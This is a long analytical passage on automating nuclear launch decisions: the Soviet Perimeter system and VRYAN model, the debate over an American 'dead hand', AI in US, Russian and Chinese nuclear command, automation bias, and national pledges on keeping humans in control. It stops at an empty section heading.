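According to Podvig (2025), the Soviet Union seems to have relied in the 1960s on raising its forces to high readiness during a crisis, and would have sent launch orders over the ordinary military communication system. That arrangement would probably have failed if a surprise attack had destroyed Moscow first. The Perimeter system was meant to get a launch order out even then.

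On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as a test of this system, after interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed key details. His account and the one by Horowitz and colleagues give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act without further orders.
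2. Sensors watch for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The system also checks whether it can still reach the General Staff.
3. If it detects explosions and nobody orders it to stop, it waits for a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour depending on the account. It then passes launch authority to officers on duty in an underground bunker.
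4. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order. Missiles that receive it launch without any action by their own crews.

In the 1984 test, the station sent its order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

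Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, also said that the final authority went to officers underground, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. A magazine article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* suggests that the person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Blair describes a smaller human role, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic.

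The difference matters a great deal, because an officer who only turns switches and cannot refuse is not a human in the loop in any useful sense. Even an officer who could refuse would have had little information, perhaps knowing only that the sensors had detected explosions and that Moscow did not answer.

### Whether the automatic trigger existed

Korobushin said in an interview that the system, which he called Dead Hand, would launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, so nobody would need to push a button. When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was off and would be on only during a crisis.

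Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave Hines and colleagues a different account nine months later. He said that he and his staff had designed the sensors and the automatic trigger, and that his director and the party secretary for military industry had approved the design. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Ogarkov's successor, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". Korobushin had told the interviewers that the trigger existed.

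Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. But several other witnesses said the trigger was deployed, for use only in crises, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

The command rockets existed, since one flew in 1984. The test can't settle the dispute about the trigger, because American radar operators tracking a missile can't tell whether an officer in a bunker launched it. Surikov had no obvious reason to say that his superiors had cancelled his design if they hadn't. Korobushin may have described the sensors and rockets correctly but left out the duty officers. On balance, the testimony fits a system with people at the last step better than a fully automatic one, but it consists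 of memories, some from a decade later.

### Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

Perimeter was secret, so it could not deter an enemy. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former officers explained that its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. Without it, a leader who received a doubtful warning would have to launch at once or risk dying before he could. Perimeter allowed him to switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning turned out to be true. In an excerpt from Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich said that the system removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

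If this worked, automation would have slowed the decision to launch nuclear weapons. But it would work only for a leader who feared for his own life more than for his missiles, because one who expected to lose the missiles would still want to launch early. Korobushin said that the Soviet command system was designed to launch while an attack was on its way, so Perimeter seems to have supplemented early launch. Surikov said that the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis, since well-informed people doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. Switching Perimeter on is also risky because it would happen in a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to look like an attack.

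The Pershing II can't have inspired the idea for Perimeter, because NATO did not deploy the missile until 1983. Blair writes that Soviet engineers devised the system in the 1970s, and Korobushin said that by 1977 the Soviet Union had developed a system that could order missile launches. The Pershing deployment may have hurried the final work, since the test came in 1984 and Perimeter reportedly entered service in 1985.

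Korobushin suggested an earlier influence. He believed that American flying command posts, under development since the early 1970s, could activate launch commands with a recording of the president's voice, and he called the 1977 Soviet system "similar but better". He did not say that the American system had led to the Soviet one. If it did, a belief about American automation would have hastened the Soviet Union's own.

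### VRYAN and the Soviet power score

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, automated a different task, estimating how close the United States was to being able to attack. In the mid-1970s it developed a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so they wanted a number they could use to tell when that moment was near.

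The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a database of tens of thousands of weighted items, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated it, and reports reportedly went to the Politburo, the top party leadership, once a month. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

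| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board's report follows this with a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the words that introduce it, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how reliable that person was. The board wrote that the model was apparently not tied to operational plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the results. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* therefore goes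 too far in calling this arrangement a "semi-automated green-light for nuclear war".

The score was also a poor measure of the danger. The size of an economy does not show whether missiles would survive an attack, and a country with 30 per cent of its rival's total power could be quite safe if its submarines were hard to find. Because the United States always counted as 100, ordinary American economic growth could bring the score closer to the critical threshold without any Soviet loss. If American power grew by 10 per cent and Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 45 would become about 41. In 1984 the score was 15 points below the supposedly safe level, but no attack came.

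According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send in information that fitted what their leaders already believed. The model turned that information into a number, which seemed to confirm the belief. Most of the top leaders had trained as engineers, so they may have trusted a calculation more than an analyst's judgment. The US Army could at least object to the missile gap estimates in a footnote, but a single score can't show disagreement.

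American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet fear was real. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 led Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland to raise their alert. A CIA analysis the next month held that Moscow was playing up the danger of war. The board reviewed the episode in 1989, using more than 75 interviews and some evidence that the CIA had lacked in 1983, and concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack. The National Security Archive (2015), which got the board's report released, notes that historians still disagree vehemently about the episode. The board's case is stronger, because propaganda alone would not explain secret orders to shorten the readiness times of missile submarines. None of this evidence connects VRYAN's scores to any decision about Perimeter.

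### How well the vulnerability argument fits the cases

The Soviet Union only partly fits the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues. Its leaders felt vulnerable, and it went further towards automatic retaliation than any other state is known to have gone. But if Surikov and Danilevich are right, senior officers considered a fully automatic trigger and rejected it while fear of a disarming strike was near its height. That fear explains why engineers proposed the system, but not why their superiors rejected the automatic trigger.

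The United States also feared losing its leaders, but it relied on officers rather than a machine to order retaliation. Blair writes that American commanders had authority to order a nuclear response if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same. If Perimeter left the final decision to an officer, both countries planned to let officers launch nuclear weapons after losing contact with their leaders. But American commanders would judge for themselves whether the conditions were met, while the Soviet Union would rely on sensors. A government's trust in its officers may therefore matter as much as its fear of the enemy.

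British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Britain is small and close to Russia, so its leaders would have little warning, but it keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea and can therefore leave the decision on whether to retaliate with a person.

China is harder to fit into the argument. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials feared missing an American attack more than they feared a false alarm, and that China was investing in AI decision support partly to recognise an attack sooner. They would expect this from a vulnerable state. But China had a small and exposed nuclear force for decades, and no public evidence shows that it ever automated a launch decision, so vulnerability alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a state automate.

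North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law may describe an automated launch system or standing orders to officers, or it may be a bluff. Any of these would make sense for a weak state whose ruler fears assassination. Few states have nuclear weapons, and those that do have strong reasons to hide such systems, so the cases can illustrate the argument but can't really test it.

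### The debate over an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand. Because they think faster and stealthier missiles may leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order, they proposed a system that would use AI and carry out responses chosen in advance. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the aim as deterring nuclear attacks on Washington. An enemy would gain little by killing the president if it knew that retaliation would follow anyway.

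One objection to automatic retaliation is that a false alarm could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBM launches with the highest confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. Perimeter would not have fired on that alarm, because it required explosions on Soviet soil as well as a loss of communication with Moscow. An American system could wait for the same evidence, but then it could not save the silo-based missiles. To launch them before the warheads landed, it would have to rely on the kind of warning that Petrov doubted.

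Modern AI does not solve this problem. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there is no data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, because there has never been one between nuclear powers. A program trained on ordinary military activity could detect that something unusual was happening, but it would have no examples of how a nuclear war starts. Requiring an officer to approve the launch helps only if the officer is willing to doubt the machine. In the Iraq War in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air defence system had the final decision on whether to fire, but they shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because they trusted the system's output.

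The required reliability is also impossible to test. Suppose that the chance of a disarming strike is 1 in 1,000 each year and that a dead hand would halve it. If an accidental launch would be as bad as the strike, the system is worth having only if it launches by accident less than once in 2,000 years. Engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without an accidental launch to be 95 per cent sure of that. Switching the system on only in a crisis gives it less time to go wrong but concentrates the risk in the weeks when false signals are most dangerous.

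Another objection is that American submarines would survive an attack. This is a good reply to the fear of losing the missiles but a weaker one to Lowther and McGiffin, who worry that nobody may be left to order the submarines to fire. The United States has other ways to deal with that risk, including officials who can succeed the president, airborne command posts and authority given to commanders in advance. These are slower than a machine, but a force that can survive for weeks does not need to respond within minutes. Advance authority has its own dangers, and Blair wanted the United States to revoke it.

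Leaders would also lose control of a dead hand once they turned it on. Suppose an enemy accidentally fired one missile that destroyed Washington. A surviving successor might accept an apology or retaliate in kind to avoid a larger war, whereas a system with a fixed response might launch hundreds of missiles before anyone could reach the successor. Designers could add rules for smaller attacks, but they would have to guess the circumstances years in advance. An enemy who knew the rules could also try to keep an attack just below their thresholds or trick the sensors. A state that wanted automation to make its threats more credible, as in the Estonia experiments, might find the loss of control useful. But Lowther and McGiffin want to prevent an attack, and for that purpose it is mostly a drawback.

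The case for a dead hand is therefore strongest for a state that expects its weapons to survive a first strike, expects its leaders to be killed, and has no officers it trusts to retaliate in their place. The United States meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but hardly the third.

### Whether a lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible

The American case depends heavily on submarines that an enemy can't find, and some writers now expect AI to change that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the same worry as Shanahan, that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also describe the worry that very advanced AI could build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

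Another version of the claim is about cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country that leads in AI could quickly build what it needs for a disarming strike, while its rivals would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

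Both versions are forecasts. The best evidence that an enemy can find submarines is from the Cold War, when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines without modern AI. Hidden forces are therefore sometimes easier to find than their owners think, but the tracking does not show that anyone could have destroyed all the submarines at once. The Soviet Union also later built much quieter ones.

Destroying all of a country's missile submarines at once would be very hard. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, and a single survivor could carry dozens of warheads. To be 99 per cent sure of success, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. It would also have to know where every submarine was at the same moment, since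 the first explosion would alert the rest. Cheaper hardware allows more search drones and weapons, but it doesn't make seawater any easier to see through.

Rendall and colleagues report an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. A defender might, for example, use decoys, jam sensors or move launchers more often. Other writers expect spies to steal any breakthrough, so a lead would not last. The forecast about cost assumes that the defender is too far behind in AI to respond, and that the leader can turn better designs into factories, weapons and trained crews before anyone notices. Large factories take years to build and are visible in satellite photographs. A rival that saw them would have time to act, though it might do so by putting its missiles on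 higher alert.

Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. The Pershing II case supports this, since Soviet planners worried about the missile even though it could not reach Moscow. Rendall and colleagues also argue that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

A dead hand would be a poor response to this fear, however. If AI could find every missile and submarine, an automatic system would have nothing left to launch. A state that believed the forecasts would do better to hide its forces more effectively or build more, and if it had no time for either, it would probably plan to launch at the first warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a Russian doctrine that already allowed a first strike in response to an attack on key parts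 of the warning or command systems. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore speed up nuclear decisions even if no government automated the final launch order.

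## How fast AI is entering nuclear command systems

By late 2026, the clearest public example of machine learning in American nuclear command was software that looks for intruders on computer networks. American officials also talk about using AI for missile warning and planning, but they have said little about what they have installed. Russia and China publish even less, so claims about their nuclear AI rest mostly on what American writers expect them to do.

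### What the United States has fielded

Computers have helped with nuclear warning since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this automation from SAGE, an early air defence network whose computers tracked aircraft on radar, to satellites that by the 1970s could automatically detect a missile's heat. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated. The older programs follow rules that people wrote, whereas machine-learning programs work out their own rules from examples, so engineers can't simply read the rules and check them.

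The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, according to Hays. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. He also said it needed data scientists and better computing platforms, and still had work to do before AI could enter nuclear systems. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the things the Pentagon was integrating in 2026, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. That general list doesn't show which nuclear systems use AI, if any do.

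Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They named cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one area where work continued. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, supported this in his statement to the Senate, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (2026). He wrote that his command was using machine learning to detect and resist attacks on its networks.

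| Use in or near American nuclear command | Public status | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detection and tracking of missiles | Fielded for decades | Hays |
| Machine learning against network intruders | In use or being introduced | Davis |
| Software agents that defend military networks | Funded research, not specifically nuclear | Hays |
| AI that tells missiles from clutter | Tested for missile defence | Hays |
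| AI that combines readings from several sensors | Being explored | Hays |
| AI that simulates an enemy's reactions for leaders | Discussed | Hays |

The missile defence tests are weak evidence that the same software would be safe for nuclear warning, because a president who believes a false warning of attack might start a war, which is far worse than wasting an interceptor on a decoy.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the bolder claim, based on contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering both the systems that predict when an enemy will launch and "left of launch" operations, which try to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. The heads of the US Army and Navy had already recommended such methods in a 2014 memo. Contracts don't show that a nuclear command relies on the resulting work. But the warning is reasonable, because an operation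 to disable a rival's missiles could start a nuclear crisis even if the United States had not decided to use a nuclear weapon.

AI could also reach nuclear decisions through conventional forces. The Pentagon is building a network (JADC2 or CJADC2) to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Hays describes it as a conventional project, but General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that it and NC3 were "intertwined", according to The Nation. If the same intelligence feeds both, a program bought to find tanks could shape a nuclear assessment. This may be why Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists complained of "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on AI in NC3 (Hirsh, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Politico, 2025).

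### Russian ideas of deterrence and AI

Russian strategists use the term "strategic deterrence" for a mixture of nuclear, conventional and non-military threats. Their plans for nuclear war include a "reciprocal-counter strike", a form of launch on warning, which depends on fast, accurate sensors. Russian planners also worry that American precision weapons could destroy much of their arsenal and that missile defences could stop what was left.

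A change in Russia's nuclear doctrine has made the warning task harder. The version that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to consider nuclear use if it has reliable information that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing its border. A ballistic missile has a hot exhaust and a fairly predictable path, but a small drone can look like a bird on radar, and an attacker can mix real drones with decoys. Militaries want machine learning to help tell these objects apart, but no public source shows whether Russia's nuclear warning crews have it.

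The best-known Russian example is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Putin unveiled in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that its existence is disputed. Putin, however, said in October 2025 that Russia had tested one. Poseidon would give Russia another way to retaliate, but it doesn't need much AI, since it could follow a fixed route to a fixed target. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, which remain an idea. The American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 because of its nuclear mission.

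In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of nuclear command and the United States doesn't. This fits the argument that states automate when they doubt they could retaliate. Horowitz adds that Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. These are reasons Russia might want AI in its nuclear command, but they don't show that it uses any.

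### What is known about China

China is building satellites and radars to detect missile attacks, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning for some of its silo-based missiles. A warning network needs a lot of software, but that software could use fixed rules, as the American system long has. The PLA's contracts and journal articles show strong interest in AI across the armed forces, but they don't establish what the nuclear forces use.

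Command of China's nuclear weapons is highly centralised under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Communist Party has never wanted local commanders to make launch decisions on their own, so its leadership has little reason to delegate those decisions to software.

But distrust of officers can also make automation attractive, because software could replace some of the people between an autocrat and the missiles. Horowitz expects this pull towards centralisation to be especially strong in Leninist states such as China. Centralised command may therefore slow the handover of launch authority while speeding up the adoption of software that sends information straight to the leader and passes on his orders.

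### Whether a rival's lead is the reason

Politico's 2025 article reported that American experts feel pressure from Russian and Chinese use of AI. The summary under its headline, as reprinted by Kritik Bakış (2025), describes the Pentagon as racing to put AI into its "weapons system to keep up with China and Russia". There is decent evidence that China and Russia are working on AI for weapons such as drones and targeting software, but claims about nuclear command need separate evidence.

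That evidence is thin. Hays writes that the United States "must anticipate" that China and Russia will put increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3, but this is a forecast. He refers to a 2023 study by CNA, an American research organisation. Horowitz thinks it is too early to measure the effects of using AI in the nuclear domain. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) calls the subject increasingly urgent because China has built up its arsenal while AI has advanced. That is a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't prove that China is ahead.

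The fear itself is much better documented. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* traces it from universities to the United Nations, Congress and American–Chinese summits.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove that Russia and China have held back, because satellite images don't show software changes. Outsiders don't know which country is ahead or whether there is much of a race. An official who cites a Russian or Chinese lead in nuclear AI should have to give the evidence for it.

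American commanders don't seem to rely on that argument in public. Cotton said he wanted AI to help people decide faster, and Davis said he wanted it to protect networks from constant attack. Davis did cite rivals to explain why the country needs new nuclear forces, but he was talking about their growing arsenals. A general can want better communications because China has more missiles without believing that China has better AI. Davis was also asking Congress for money, so he had a strong reason to mention a gap in nuclear AI if he thought one existed and could discuss it openly. Commanders may say something different in secret briefings.

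### Old equipment, more data and fewer people

Much of the pressure to modernise would exist even if no rival had AI. Davis wrote that the president relies on communications built on "Cold War-era architecture". The Air Force has only four flying command posts and has taken unused parts from a retired NASA Boeing 747 to keep them flying. Hays notes that many components of NC3 use analogue technology that the Pentagon is only now replacing.

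Replacing an old radio with digital equipment doesn't require AI, but it makes AI easier to add, because a program can learn only from data that a computer can read. Digital equipment also gives hackers more to attack, so modernisation has helped create the need for cyber defence, the one use of machine learning that the Air Force openly describes.

Another reason for using AI is the amount of data that warning crews now handle. They have more sensors than they used to, more objects in orbit to track, and missiles that manoeuvre in flight. Hays thinks AI could help distinguish real launches from space debris and reflected sunlight. Sunlight on clouds caused the alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, so a better filter could make war less likely.

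The Air Force is also short of staff, with about 80 per cent of posts filled on average in the ten nuclear career fields that Davis considers critical. He wants to recruit and keep more specialists, but a commander in his position might also be tempted to let software do some of the work. That software need not be AI. For example, one of his airmen wrote a program that replaced a large collection of outdated trackers and saves more than 10,000 working hours a year.

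Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University, has heard some commanders ask for AI that would use wargame results to tell them what to do in a crisis, according to Futurism. If such a system gave bad advice, they might find out only after following it.

### What slows adoption

In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere in the department. He told Common Dreams that he hesitated only over nuclear command, because the technology was immature and would need a lot of testing. Leaders are also cautious because they dislike giving up control, which Horowitz thinks predictions of full automation often overlook. Giving up control may win a standoff, because only the opponent can then back down, but most leaders would rather keep it.

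The lack of data on nuclear attacks is another obstacle. American satellites have detected a great many real missile launches, in tests and in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and warning software could learn from those to recognise a missile by its exhaust. Horowitz's claim that the software would have to learn from simulated attacks is therefore too strong for that narrow task. But it could not learn from those launches how to tell a surprise nuclear attack from a large conventional strike. A general who hears that the software has been right about thousands of launches may not notice that nobody has tested whether it can make that distinction.

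Certification causes further delay. Davis's command recently reviewed more than 4,200 pieces of nuclear-certified equipment. Engineers can certify a radio and leave it alone for years, but a machine-learning program may behave differently each time they retrain it, so they would have to repeat at least some of the tests. This retesting would be very hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's target of getting new commercial models to users within 30 days. Horowitz says the fear that nobody can fully validate such systems is a key obstacle to adopting AI in critical parts of the American military.

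Accuracy that would be excellent in a program that schedules repairs is too low for nuclear command, where an error is far more serious. If sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous signals a day and a program classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly, it still makes about one mistake a day, which officers have to catch.

More pressing problems have also drawn attention away from AI. Vaddi recalled colleagues asking why nuclear policy needed to deal with AI at all when they already had to worry about how many weapons the country needed and about delays to expensive programmes.

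### How confidence in a technology rises and falls

Horowitz bases his argument on the observation that the same military can be too eager for a technology at one time and too wary of it at another. People tend to expect too much of a new technology, so they may field it too early and stop looking for its mistakes. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust. If the technology keeps improving, they end up trusting it less than they should, which he calls a trust gap. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

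His historical example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked. Their army probably fought less well as a result. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board, even when a drone had identical capabilities.

Too little trust can also be dangerous in nuclear warning. A good program might recognise a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time to think, but only if officers were willing to use it. Horowitz accepts that a slight trust gap could be useful, since a somewhat sceptical officer is more likely to notice when the program is wrong.

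This argument helps explain when fear of a rival would do the most harm. While people overrate a technology, a report that the enemy has it sounds alarming, and copying the enemy looks like an easy remedy. Once they have seen the technology fail, the same report may have little effect, or may even persuade them to adopt something that works by then. Horowitz thinks the worst case is when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before anyone has fixed its serious faults. Slow technical progress can therefore be fairly safe because militaries wait, and very fast progress can also be fairly safe if engineers fix the faults first. He still thinks a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate will matter most.

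Horowitz gives no dates for the cycle, and a government can't easily tell which period it is in. He acknowledges that some products, including DVD players, never went through one. AI is also many technologies, and one institution can adopt some faster than others. In 2026 the Pentagon was rolling out commercial AI models to its staff as fast as it could, while its nuclear commanders moved cautiously.

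Calibration also requires feedback. Warning officers can learn how often a program raises false alarms because they see that no missiles arrive. But unless a surprise nuclear attack happens, they can't learn how often the program would miss one, and may still have to guess however many years they use it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 by asking students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had only the gauges. On the six occasions when the aid failed to mention something that needed a response, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. On other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges showed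 to be wrong. Students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had learned that the gauges were always reliable.

The experiment shows that adding a fairly reliable aid can make people perform worse than they would alone, because they stop checking. The participants were students at a desk rather than trained officers, and no lives were at stake.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it, but the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers couldn't randomly assign knowledge of AI, so the study doesn't prove that training would have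 the same effect, but it suggests that a short introductory course could leave officers overconfident.

Some accidents blamed on automation bias are poor examples of it. In the Air France crash of 2009, which Horowitz cites as a case of pilots trusting the autopilot over their own judgement, the autopilot had disconnected before the pilots lost control. People can also do worse than their equipment. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending.

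### What a person at the final step decides

Suppose that 500 reports reach a command centre in one hour of a crisis. In 450 of them, the rival's movements look like an exercise, and in 50 they look like preparations for an attack. A program designed to find signs of attack shows senior officers the 20 most alarming reports. The officers discuss them carefully, the president makes the final decision, and no machine launches anything. But the officers and the president have based their judgment on a selection that makes the situation look more frightening than the full set of reports does.

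Software could also weaken the rule that warning should come from two independent kinds of sensor. If infrared satellites and radars each give a false sign of attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one program interprets both sets of data, and on one day in 100,000 it makes the same mistake about each, both would be wrong on the same day about once in 250 years. Officers would still see two sources that agree and would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

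Hays rates automated sorting of information as a medium risk and AI that carries out a nuclear strike without human authorisation as a high one. Those ratings are sensible if both happen, but the medium risk may deserve more attention because many people want automated sorting, while no US official is publicly proposing to let AI launch a strike on its own. Hays also rates another quiet change as a medium risk, in which software reroutes messages around damaged links and accidentally leaves out somebody who should have taken part in the decision.

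He proposes designing the displays to improve the quality of the decision. A screen could show leaders several possible explanations and the trade-offs between responses, including diplomatic ones, instead of asking for a yes or no. This would be easy to use in a crisis that lasted days, but a president with less than ten minutes could probably consider only one or two alternatives. Faster detection might add a few minutes, as Horowitz suggests, but a government that feared losing its silo-based missiles could use the extra time to launch them earlier instead of thinking longer.

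## Whether rules on human control slow deployment

Government rules meant to keep people in control of weapons range from one-sentence promises about nuclear launch to an American directive that requires senior officials to review some weapons before troops get them. A rule can slow deployment only if it forbids or delays something a military wants to do, and few of these clearly do.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it covers | Who checks | What it leaves open |
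|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, August 2022 | Nuclear use without human control of critical steps | United States, Britain, France | Each government checks itself | Which steps are critical |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | United States, China | Nobody | Everything that informs the decision |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI that weakens nuclear safeguards | US government | Congress, through ordinary oversight | AI in warning and planning |
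| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command without human control and oversight | All states, but without legal force | Nobody | What counts as control |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Some autonomous weapons without senior review | US Defense Department | The department's own officials | Weapons that pass review or are exempt |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nothing enforceable | States that endorse it | Nobody | How each state applies it |

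### Promises about nuclear launch

The American pledge not to use AI for decisions on nuclear use met very little resistance inside the government. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in mid-2021, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested it, defence officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review more or less because officials had bigger problems. Someone would probably have fought the pledge if it had threatened a programme.

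In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This could be a demanding rule, because "informing," read strictly, would cover a program that chooses which reports of an attack reach the president. But the three governments have not published a list of critical actions, so each can decide that what its own software does isn't critical.

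When the Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026, it promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions but left out the phrase about all critical actions. Read strictly, the new wording could require only one person anywhere in the process, though the drafters may only have wanted to shorten the sentence.

President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the joint pledge because it does not mention the information behind the decision. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call the statement an agreement. American officials had worked for a couple of years to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of one meeting. AI Frontiers argues that the two leaders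 found the statement easy to accept because neither would have handed such a decision to AI. In November 2025, a Chinese white paper added that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control.

Russia has promised less than the United States. The American official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment, as Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. That describes what Russia says it does now, but doesn't promise that a person will approve every launch. A duty officer in Perimeter's bunker might be enough to fit that description.

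In December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The terms are vague, but a treaty could define them, and Russia has obstructed the negotiations where states might do so.

India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse that principle. The Arms Control Association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

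### What Congress wrote into law

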